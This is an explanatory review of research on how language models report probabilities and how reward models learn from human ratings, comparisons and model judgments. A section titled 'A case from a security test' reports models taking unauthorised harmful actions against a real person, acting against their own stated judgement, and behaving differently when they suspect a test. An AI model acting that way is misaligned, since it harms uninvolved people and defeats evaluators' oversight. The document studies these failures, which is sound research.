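The condition follows because a roughly rational agent decides based on its belief and how bad each possible error would be, perhaps with some randomness. If it holds the same belief about two patients, it should be equally likely to make any given decision about either, so its decisions can't distinguish patients who are ill from those who aren't when its belief about them is the same. Yamin and colleagues prove this without assuming how bad each error is.

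Yamin and colleagues assume that the loss depends only on the decision and the outcome. A doctor who worries more about missing a disease in older patients would fail the test if older patients were also more often ill, even if every probability the doctor reported was honest. They exclude such preferences because losses that could vary freely with the patient could explain any pattern of decisions.

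An agent that reports random numbers and decides at random would satisfy sufficiency, so a second condition is needed. As the reported probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards decisions that are worth more if the patient is ill. When data meet both conditions, some roughly rational agent with the reported beliefs could have produced them.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four conditions (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children). The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted the outcome from the reported probability, then added the decision and measured how far the squared error fell. It fell by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with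 high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Some combinations had larger reductions, such as 22% for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease.

The models did better on the second condition. Their decisions clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly moved in the wrong direction in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. In the other six, the data were consistent with decisions that sometimes stayed the same as the reported probability rose.

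A failure of sufficiency may suggest that a model's decision uses information that its reported probability leaves out, but it could also result from noise. The probability and the decision came from separate conversations, and a model's estimate for one patient can vary between conversations. Two noisy estimates together are more informative than either alone, so the decision could add information even if every reported probability matched the model's estimate in that conversation. Averaging many reported probabilities for each patient before adding the decision would help separate the two explanations.

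Passing both tests does not prove that a model is honest either. Suppose a model halves every probability before reporting it. An observer could double each report to recover the original belief, so the reports would contain the same information and still rise and fall with the decisions. The model would pass both tests while understating every risk by half. In deployment, the tests can therefore show that a reported probability doesn't fully account for a decision, but not that the model reported its belief sincerely.

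### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a belief from many of a model's answers and test how well that belief predicts the rest, rather than checking one reported probability. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game where players hide their roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

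For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability and two for a choice among broad levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes/no decision, they use

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β above zero

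Each prompt has its own α and β. When β is large, the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as its belief rises, and α determines where it switches. For example, if β is 1 and α is 0.69, the model is equally likely to give either answer when its belief is one third. The formula is deliberately restrictive because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode almost any behaviour in a single number.

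For the most capable models, the inferred belief predicted held-out answers with a *concordance* between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, and guessing scores 0.5. Weak models scored much lower, so a single belief describes their behaviour poorly.

Smolin and Wilder then asked how much of this predictive power comes from the one numerical probability. They compared how far each method rises above guessing:

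share recovered = (concordance from the reported probability − 0.5) / (concordance from all the other answers − 0.5)

If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the reported probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The actual share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. The weak models' reported probabilities are therefore a poor summary of beliefs that were already only loosely connected to their decisions.

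This does not necessarily conflict with the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, because the two studies set different standards. The sufficiency test checks whether the report leaves out any information about the real outcome, while Smolin and Wilder measure how well the report predicts the model's own behaviour. A report that recovers 90% of the predictive power still leaves something out, and the sufficiency test will detect the omission if the sample is large enough. A model can also be predictable but wrong if it consistently acts on a mistaken belief.

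Smolin and Wilder also tested procedure invariance directly by presenting the same decision in three ways. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another said that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. With belief z, the bet has a positive expected value when

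2z − (1 − z) > 0, which means z > 1/3

All three prompts should therefore produce the same decisions. Weaker models often required a higher probability to bet than to act under the other instructions, so the same belief could lead to a yes under one prompt and a no under another. Risk aversion could justify some of this difference. The differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail.

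A further experiment shows that a model may not have a single belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then drew several probability reports from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in a model's reports on the same case. Variation between conversations therefore plausibly contributed to the failures of sufficiency. A probability reported in a fresh conversation also may not match the belief that an agent holds after an hour of work.

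For deployment, these results support asking a capable model for a probability when it is about to make a single, well-defined decision. They don't cover long tasks, in which a model makes many decisions and may never stop to assess the risk.

### A case from a security test

The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that it had seen models take unauthorised actions against real people during a cybersecurity test in July (AISI, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack someone who had no part in the exercise. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

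Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the action.

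As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 more often said that the action would harm a real person and was not allowed. After about four additions, it usually gave this answer. But its behavior did not change, and it still took the action in every run with all 16 additions. When the summary also told it explicitly not to act, it took the action in only 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models compared often took an action that they labeled harmful when asked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Asking about harm may lead a model to identify harm it would otherwise have missed, so its answer does not show that it took the harm into account when it acted.

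The models' written reasoning supports this. In runs where a model went ahead, its reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did consider who the target was, it often decided on weak grounds that the person was part of the simulation. When asked separately, then, the models made a judgement that they often did not make during the task. This leaves open whether that judgement or their conduct in the task should count as their own view. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may influence answers to direct questions more than conduct in long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this.

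The original incident is direct evidence of conduct towards a real person, which none of the experiments on values or beliefs provides. But it is one incident, in a test with some safeguards switched off, so it can't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The replays provide many more observations, but they are simulated, and a model may recognise this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better, which they think may partly reflect its awareness that it might be under test. They still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described its real target as simulated.

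## Reward models fitted to human ratings and comparisons

The people whose judgments train reward models also answer differently depending on how they are asked. For example, people who see responses A and B side by side might pick A 70% of the time, while another group that scores the same responses one at a time might give A an average of 6.8 out of 10 and B an average of 7.4.

A reward model trained on the comparisons scores A 0.85 higher than B under the Bradley-Terry formula, while one trained on the ratings scores B higher. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits a separate reward model to each kind of data, using squared error for ratings and the standard loss for comparisons. Each model can fit its own data well, and examining either one alone would not reveal that the other disagrees.

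Developers can also convert the ratings into comparisons and pool the two sets. If 60% of raters score B higher, A wins 40% of the converted comparisons. In an equal mix A then wins 55% of the time, and the fitted difference shrinks to ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. What was a reversal now looks like a near-tie. Other mixes give other answers:

| Share of the data from direct comparisons | How often A wins | Fitted reward of A minus B |
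|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

The winner therefore depends on how much of each kind of data the developer collected. The developer can detect this only from data that records the format of each judgment, because the fitted reward would also be 0.20 if everybody picked A 55% of the time under both formats. With 100 independent judgments of each kind, a gap as wide as 70% versus 40% would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

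### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses. Alpaca-7B wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 scored the responses individually from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. They also hired 26 crowdworkers to judge 500 of the pairs. Thirteen rated the responses and the other 13 compared them, with four people judging each item.

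The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, treating equal scores as a tie, and checked them against the comparisons.

| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time, but most of those disagreements involved a tie in one format. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. If the two formats were unrelated, the winners would differ about half the time.

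The human figures also mix the effect of format with ordinary disagreement between people, since nobody did both tasks. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by checking one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%, so changing the format as well as the people did not visibly lower agreement. Format may still have some effect, because the table combines several people's answers in each format, and combined answers should be more stable than one person's.

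GPT-3.5 is a cleaner case because the same model gave both the ratings and the comparisons, with randomness turned off. When its comparison contradicted its ratings, the two scores were usually close. They differed by 1.12 points on average, and the smallest possible difference is 1.

Some annotators' explanations suggest that more than noise is involved. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that mentioned two people once each. Three raters gave a short attempt 4, 4 and 5, and gave a rambling one 2, 1 and 2 because it broke nearly every rule. Three other people compared the attempts, and two of them preferred the rambling one. One of those two wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the other boring. The model judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment also enforced instructions more strictly when scoring than when comparing. But *Peering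 Through Preferences* also mentions an opposite case, in which accuracy counted for more in the comparison, so these examples don't establish a general direction.

### When the test matches the training data

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. This method uses only the order of the rewards, so a lead of 0.20 counts as much as a lead of 0.85. Judges then evaluated the selected responses against responses from an older OpenAI model, again using either ratings or comparisons.

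When people judged by comparison, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people judged by ratings, the ratings-trained model was slightly ahead, with a gain of 5.0 points over ordinary responses, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead in this experiment and three variations.

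| Experiment | Judge | Lead when judged by comparison | Lead when judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | +5.9 points | −0.7 |
| Different reward model (RoBERTa) | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| RoBERTa, with ratings converted to pairs | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca trained further on the picks | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, the reward model did better when the test used the same format as its training data. In the third row, both reward models used the same kind of penalty, so the judgments themselves must have caused the difference.

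The human result is weak evidence of a reversal because the lead was only 0.7 points, and with 553 instructions, random error in each win rate is about two points. When people gave ratings, the comparison-trained model's advantage disappeared, but the data don't show that it became a disadvantage. The reversals are clearer when GPT-3.5 is the evaluator, but GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels, so it was grading models trained on its own judgments. Still, a developer who tests a reward model in only one feedback format could easily mistake a match between the training and test formats for an improvement in quality.

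### The same annotators in both formats

In later datasets, the same people both rated and compared responses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score two responses from 1 to 5 and then say which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. Comparisons still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores.

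This agreement is much closer than what Bansal and colleagues found, but the study's design encourages it. Annotators saw both responses throughout, and someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 3 is likely to prefer the first. Wang and colleagues also dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most. Their data show that ratings and comparisons can agree when people give them together, but this is weak evidence about ratings given in isolation.

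The format also made little difference to accuracy. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the best model trained only on ratings reached 93.0% and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7%. The comparison data included how strong each preference was, and without that information accuracy was only 91.5%. Training on ratings and then comparisons gave 93.7%. Two models that are each about 93% accurate could still disagree on as many as 14% of the pairs.

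Researchers have also tried using ratings and comparisons for different purposes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more with one another when comparing (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhao and colleagues therefore ordered the paintings mainly by the comparisons and set the scale using ratings on which the experts agreed. Two statistical methods of doing this gave the same result for 98.5% of pairs.

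In the invented example, this approach would rank A above B because people preferred A when comparing the two. Agreement between experts only partly justifies trusting the comparison format, since a bias they all share when comparing would also make them agree. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) instead recommend collecting order and distance in a single answer. They tested six interfaces on 360 people and favour one in which people rank several options at once and mark how far apart the options are.

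### Labels without a settled preference

All these methods assume that annotators have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have none. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The researchers draw on survey research and on the studies of constructed preferences that followed Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, and they sort annotators' answers into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which some annotators scored the same response more than once on a 100-point scale.

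| Kind of answer | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
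| Measurement artifact: the task or the annotator's attention failed | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, perhaps not fully formed | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for whether an annotator has a settled preference. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. People with a settled preference should give similar answers each time. The checks can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader, because that person's answers will be consistent.

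Few datasets allow such checks. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had given identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common each kind is among all labels. They also relied heavily on subject matter to classify the cases, counting every greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude. But an annotator might have a reason to score the same greeting differently, for instance if the responses shown beside it were better the second time.

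A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a rewording of it 0.

Such inconsistency could bias a reward model as well as add noise. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgments too permissive. A simpler possible explanation is that people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a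 better reward model.

### Is changing one's mind with the context a mistake?

An annotator can reasonably judge the neutral answer about Kanye balanced one day, when they notice its fairness, and evasive the next, when they notice its lack of frankness. On this view, an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, and a reward model should learn it as one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They object only to treating answers this way when there is no preference behind them or when they follow irrelevant features such as wording.

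A 75% preference is an average over a particular mix of contexts, just as the 55% in the pooled example is an average over a particular mix of formats. The defence therefore also requires annotators to meet roughly the same mix of contexts as the model's users, since otherwise the average is not a good guide for training. If annotators mostly compare polished answers quickly while users read single answers at length, the average may be wrong for users even though every label was sensible.

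Another reply is that developers can handle inconsistency with better statistics. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, estimates each annotator's reliability and the true preference on each pair, then gives more weight to the consistent labels. This should help with careless annotators, but the method assumes that each comparison has one true answer. If most annotators compare and a few rate, it may treat the raters as unreliable only because they answered in a different format.

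### Changing how annotators answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to make people answer as the statistical model assumes, rather than fitting the model to people. Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew the correct reward.

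A person could compare two paths by the points each collects, which is what most algorithms assume. Or they could go by *regret*, which measures how far a path falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (points collected + best total from where the path ends)

Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best total is 45. One path takes three moves directly away from the goal and collects two coins, scoring −1 point. It ends eight moves from the goal, where the best remaining total is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4. The other path takes three moves straight towards the goal, scoring −3 points with no regret. Under the logistic formula, the first path has an 88% chance of being preferred if people compare points, while the second has a 98% chance if they compare regret. An algorithm designed for one standard will therefore misinterpret the choices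 of people who use the other.

The researchers tried several ways to push people towards each standard, then compared their choices with a control group's. They also fitted reward functions to the choices and checked how often those functions led to near-optimal play.

| Intervention | Standard | Did choices move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's points or regret | Points | Yes | Yes |
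| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | Points | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Points | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change only the question | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

The wording experiment is the easiest to copy. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In another version with random teleporting tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved choices significantly towards regret. The researchers had written that question to encourage a different standard, so a developer can't assume that a question will have its intended effect.

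These groups had only nine or ten people each, apart from about 40 in the experiment that displayed the numbers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the improvements in learned reward from graphs, not with a statistical test. One of those improvements appeared even though choices had not measurably changed, which is a reason for caution.

People may also ignore a reward score they are shown. In the robotics paper *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated movements, and the screen showed each movement's total reward as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the movement with the lower total, since a movement with a high total can still look clumsy.

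### Measuring preferences or shaping them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express a preference without changing the underlying reward. This is plausible in the grid game, where the points were fixed in advance and a better question helped the algorithm recover them.

When people judge a model's responses, there are no such points to recover. Training may help an annotator who already has a settled view report it accurately. But if they form the view while answering, training supplies part of their method, and the resulting reward partly reflects the trainer. Even in the game, training sometimes pulled people away from their usual way of choosing. After the switch to the new game, regret fitted the control group's choices better than points fitted the choices of people trained on points.

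To test whether training raters measures their preferences or shapes them, researchers could train one group to judge by outcomes and another to judge by regret, then fit each group's answers with the matching formula. If the same underlying reward produced both sets of answers, the two fitted rewards should agree. An untrained third group would show whether that shared reward also matches what people ordinarily choose. Some differences between the groups would be informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that judging by outcomes reveals that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judging by regret reveals that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

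Whether shaping is objectionable also depends on the annotators' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. If annotators stand in for the designers, the purpose of training them is to make them judge as the designers would. If they provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, training can teach them to look more carefully, but steering their answers ruins the evidence. If they have authority to decide how a system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might, steering them takes that authority away.

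Outsiders can rarely tell which of these is happening. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public reports and product documents since 2017 and found that they disclose too little about human feedback to evaluate whose views the systems reflect. Publishing the questions, the training materials and the format of each label would let other researchers fit a reward model to each format separately and find reversals that a pooled reward hides.

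## Training on a model's own judgments or probabilities

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model to produce the reward. They can ask the model which responses are good, or use its probabilities to measure which responses it has become more likely to write. The two methods can rank the same responses differently, so the choice between them affects what the next model learns.

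### Rewards from verdicts and rewards from probabilities

The simplest reward of the first kind is a model judge's rating or choice. A developer can also fit a reward model to many such verdicts. Researchers call this an *explicit reward model*, because its added layer outputs the reward directly:

explicit reward = u · h

Here h is the network's internal state, written as a list of numbers, and u is the list of weights in the added layer.

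The *implicit reward* needs no added layer. It compares the probability that a model π gives a response with the probability from the *reference model* π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the same model from before training:

implicit reward = β log(π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt))

If the constant β is 0.1 and training makes a response 20 times more probable, its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30.

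This formula follows from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The best compromise gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(response | prompt) × e^(reward/β)

Solving for the reward gives the formula above plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, so this term cancels when we compare two responses. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry penalty and trains the language model on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model.

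The implicit reward measures a change in probability, so it can rank two responses differently than the probability itself does. Suppose people prefer response A to response B, but the reference model gives A a log-probability of −120 and B one of −80. Training raises A's to −110 and leaves B's unchanged. With β at 0.1, A's reward is now 1 and B's is 0, but the model is still e^30 times more likely to write B.

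### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Preference-trained models often give rejected responses higher probabilities than preferred ones, although many researchers in 2024 assumed that the training teaches them to do the opposite. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60%. On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four models scored 40% to 42%. Length partly explains these low scores, since preferred responses are often longer and long texts have lower probabilities. With probabilities adjusted for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%.

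Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share α of people prefer the first response, a perfectly trained model satisfies

π(preferred) / π(rejected) = (π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

With α at 0.7 and β at 0.1, the last factor is about 4,800. So if the reference model was 10,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one, the trained model will still favour the rejected one. But this limit explains little of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for typical values of β, perfect training would give the four models ranking accuracies of 93% to 99%, before any adjustment for length.

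A closer look at the DPO penalty shows why training stops so far short. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the penalty falls to

−log σ(βc)

In the example with A and B, c is 40. The penalty has already dropped from 0.69 to 0.31, but the order will not flip until the penalty falls to 0.018. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly by the time it did best on held-out data. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

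DPO may still have worked by its own standard, because the implicit reward can be right where the probability is wrong. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since a model writes according to its probabilities. However, ranking accuracy is also an imperfect guide to what a model writes. They had GPT-4 compare 500 of the trained model's responses with another model's and calculated the *win rate*, the share of comparisons the trained model won. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability a model gains in its first stage of training.

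Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point to another reason for the mismatch. Ranking accuracy counts every pair in a dataset equally, even if the model would almost never write either response. A model could correctly rank A above B while giving each a one-in-a-million chance, and almost always write something worse than both. Zhang and Ranganath require that a measure rise with the chance that people prefer a response, and that it weight prompts, responses and rival responses by how often they occur. They prove that only the win rate and its close variants meet both conditions.

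They also show that a lower DPO penalty does not guarantee a higher win rate. Methods that target the win rate directly have this guarantee, but they were hard to train and so did worse in the experiments than the theory suggests. The proof also takes people's preferences as given. If ratings and comparisons favour different responses, each format has its own win rate, and the proof provides no basis for choosing between them.

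### Why the two rewards generalise differently

Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards tend to rank new responses less accurately than explicit rewards do. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of reward from the same six small models, with the same preference pairs and the same penalty, so only the formula for the reward differed. The table shows how often each gave the preferred response the higher reward.

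| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
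| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the fifth row, the two rewards must have disagreed on at least 47% of pairs on average, even though they were trained on the same data.

One explanation in the literature was that an implicit reward is harder to learn. Raising a response's reward means raising its probability, so the model must seemingly learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that this is not necessary. For every right answer's reward to exceed every wrong answer's by a margin δ, the total probability of right answers needs to grow by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β), which is about 148 when δ/β is 5. A model that originally found a right answer once in a trillion attempts could then become a perfect verifier and still find one only about once in seven billion.

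They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. After Pythia-1B was trained on correct and incorrect routes, its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward's 98.0%. The model could not write any correct routes, even for networks in its training data.

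Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording instead. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, while an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a model can answer a question in four ways, and training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No" by raising the score for "Yes" by 1 and lowering the score for "No" by 1.

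| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.36 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Its reward also equals that of "Nope", so the model has learned nothing about agreement in general. Razin and colleagues prove that this tie always occurs for unseen one-token answers if the network's internal states stay fixed. They also show that, with longer responses, training can even lower the reward of texts that resemble the preferred ones in meaning and raise the reward of texts that resemble the rejected ones.

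In a further experiment, four small models learned to prefer handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards were both perfectly accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward remained perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward almost always favored the wrong response.

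Razin and colleagues also tested a judge that reads a response and answers whether it is good, using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about explicit rewards also held for this judge. The important difference is therefore between the probability of a verdict on a response and the probability of the response itself. Whether the verdict comes from an added layer or from a word matters less.

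After training on chat, implicit rewards were ten points more accurate on maths and code. Sensitivity to wording does not explain this result, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. None of their models had more than 8 billion parameters, so these gaps may not be the same size in much larger models.

### Judging by guessing the instruction

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, an alternative to both kinds of reward for small models. FLIP shows a model only the response and asks it to write the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The closer this guess is to the real instruction, the higher the reward. If the question was which animal symbolises the United States and the response is about pandas, the model may guess that the question was about China, and the reward would be low.

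FLIP measures closeness as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both instructions. Take the question "What is soil degradation?" A short definition might lead to the guess "Define 'soil degradation'", which scores 4/7, or 0.57. A response that also lists causes might lead to "Explain soil degradation, and its causes", which scores lower, at 4/10, or 0.40, because the causes weren't part of the question.

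Guessing the instruction is related to the frequency correction used in FLORA. Bayes' rule gives

log P(instruction | response) − log P(instruction) = log P(response | instruction) − log P(response)

The right side is the response's log-probability, corrected for how common the response is regardless of the instruction. The left side measures how much the response reveals about the instruction. FLIP only approximates this measure, because it makes one guess at the instruction and counts matching words. A real model's probabilities also may not obey the rule.

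Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each had to identify the best of four responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers compared FLIP with three direct methods: rating each response, comparing pairs, and ranking all four at once.

| What the responses differed in | Most accurate direct method | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3% | 59.6% |
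| Factual accuracy | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Maths | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| Average | 21.0% | 34.5% |

Nearly all of FLIP's advantage over guessing comes from the first row, and its average on the other three is 26.1%. The direct methods did worse than guessing, which suggests that poor judgment was only part of their problem. One model with a billion parameters picked the best response 1.7% of the time when comparing pairs. Ties or unusable answers probably account for some of this, and they would make FLIP look better by comparison. Direct judging did better than FLIP where a small model could check the work. On maths, Qwen3 4B and 8B both reached 35.7% by rating responses, compared with 29.4% and 31.0% with FLIP.

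Wang and colleagues also used FLIP to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 or 64.9, depending on which of two small models supplied the reward. When the reward came from the same small models' ratings instead, the average rose to 63.5 or 64.1.

Wang and colleagues suggest that FLIP works because small models are better at generating than at judging. This is plausible, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that guessing the instruction is a good way to detect a change of topic. Comparing FLIP with a program that only measures topic similarity between the response and the instruction would help show which explanation is right. A response can also earn a higher reward from FLIP by restating the instruction. When Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into bad responses, FLIP was still more accurate than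 direct judging was under comparable attacks. They did not train a model long enough against such an attack to show whether this weakness would grow.

### Cycles in a judge's verdicts

Circular preferences in model judges also matter for training, because no set of rewards can agree with every verdict in a cycle. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often cycles occur when a model judges every pair among four responses. On average, 4.9% of prompts produced at least one cycle, and the highest rate was 6.7%, for Qwen3-32B. Random verdicts would produce a cycle for 62.5% of prompts, so these judges were mostly coherent.

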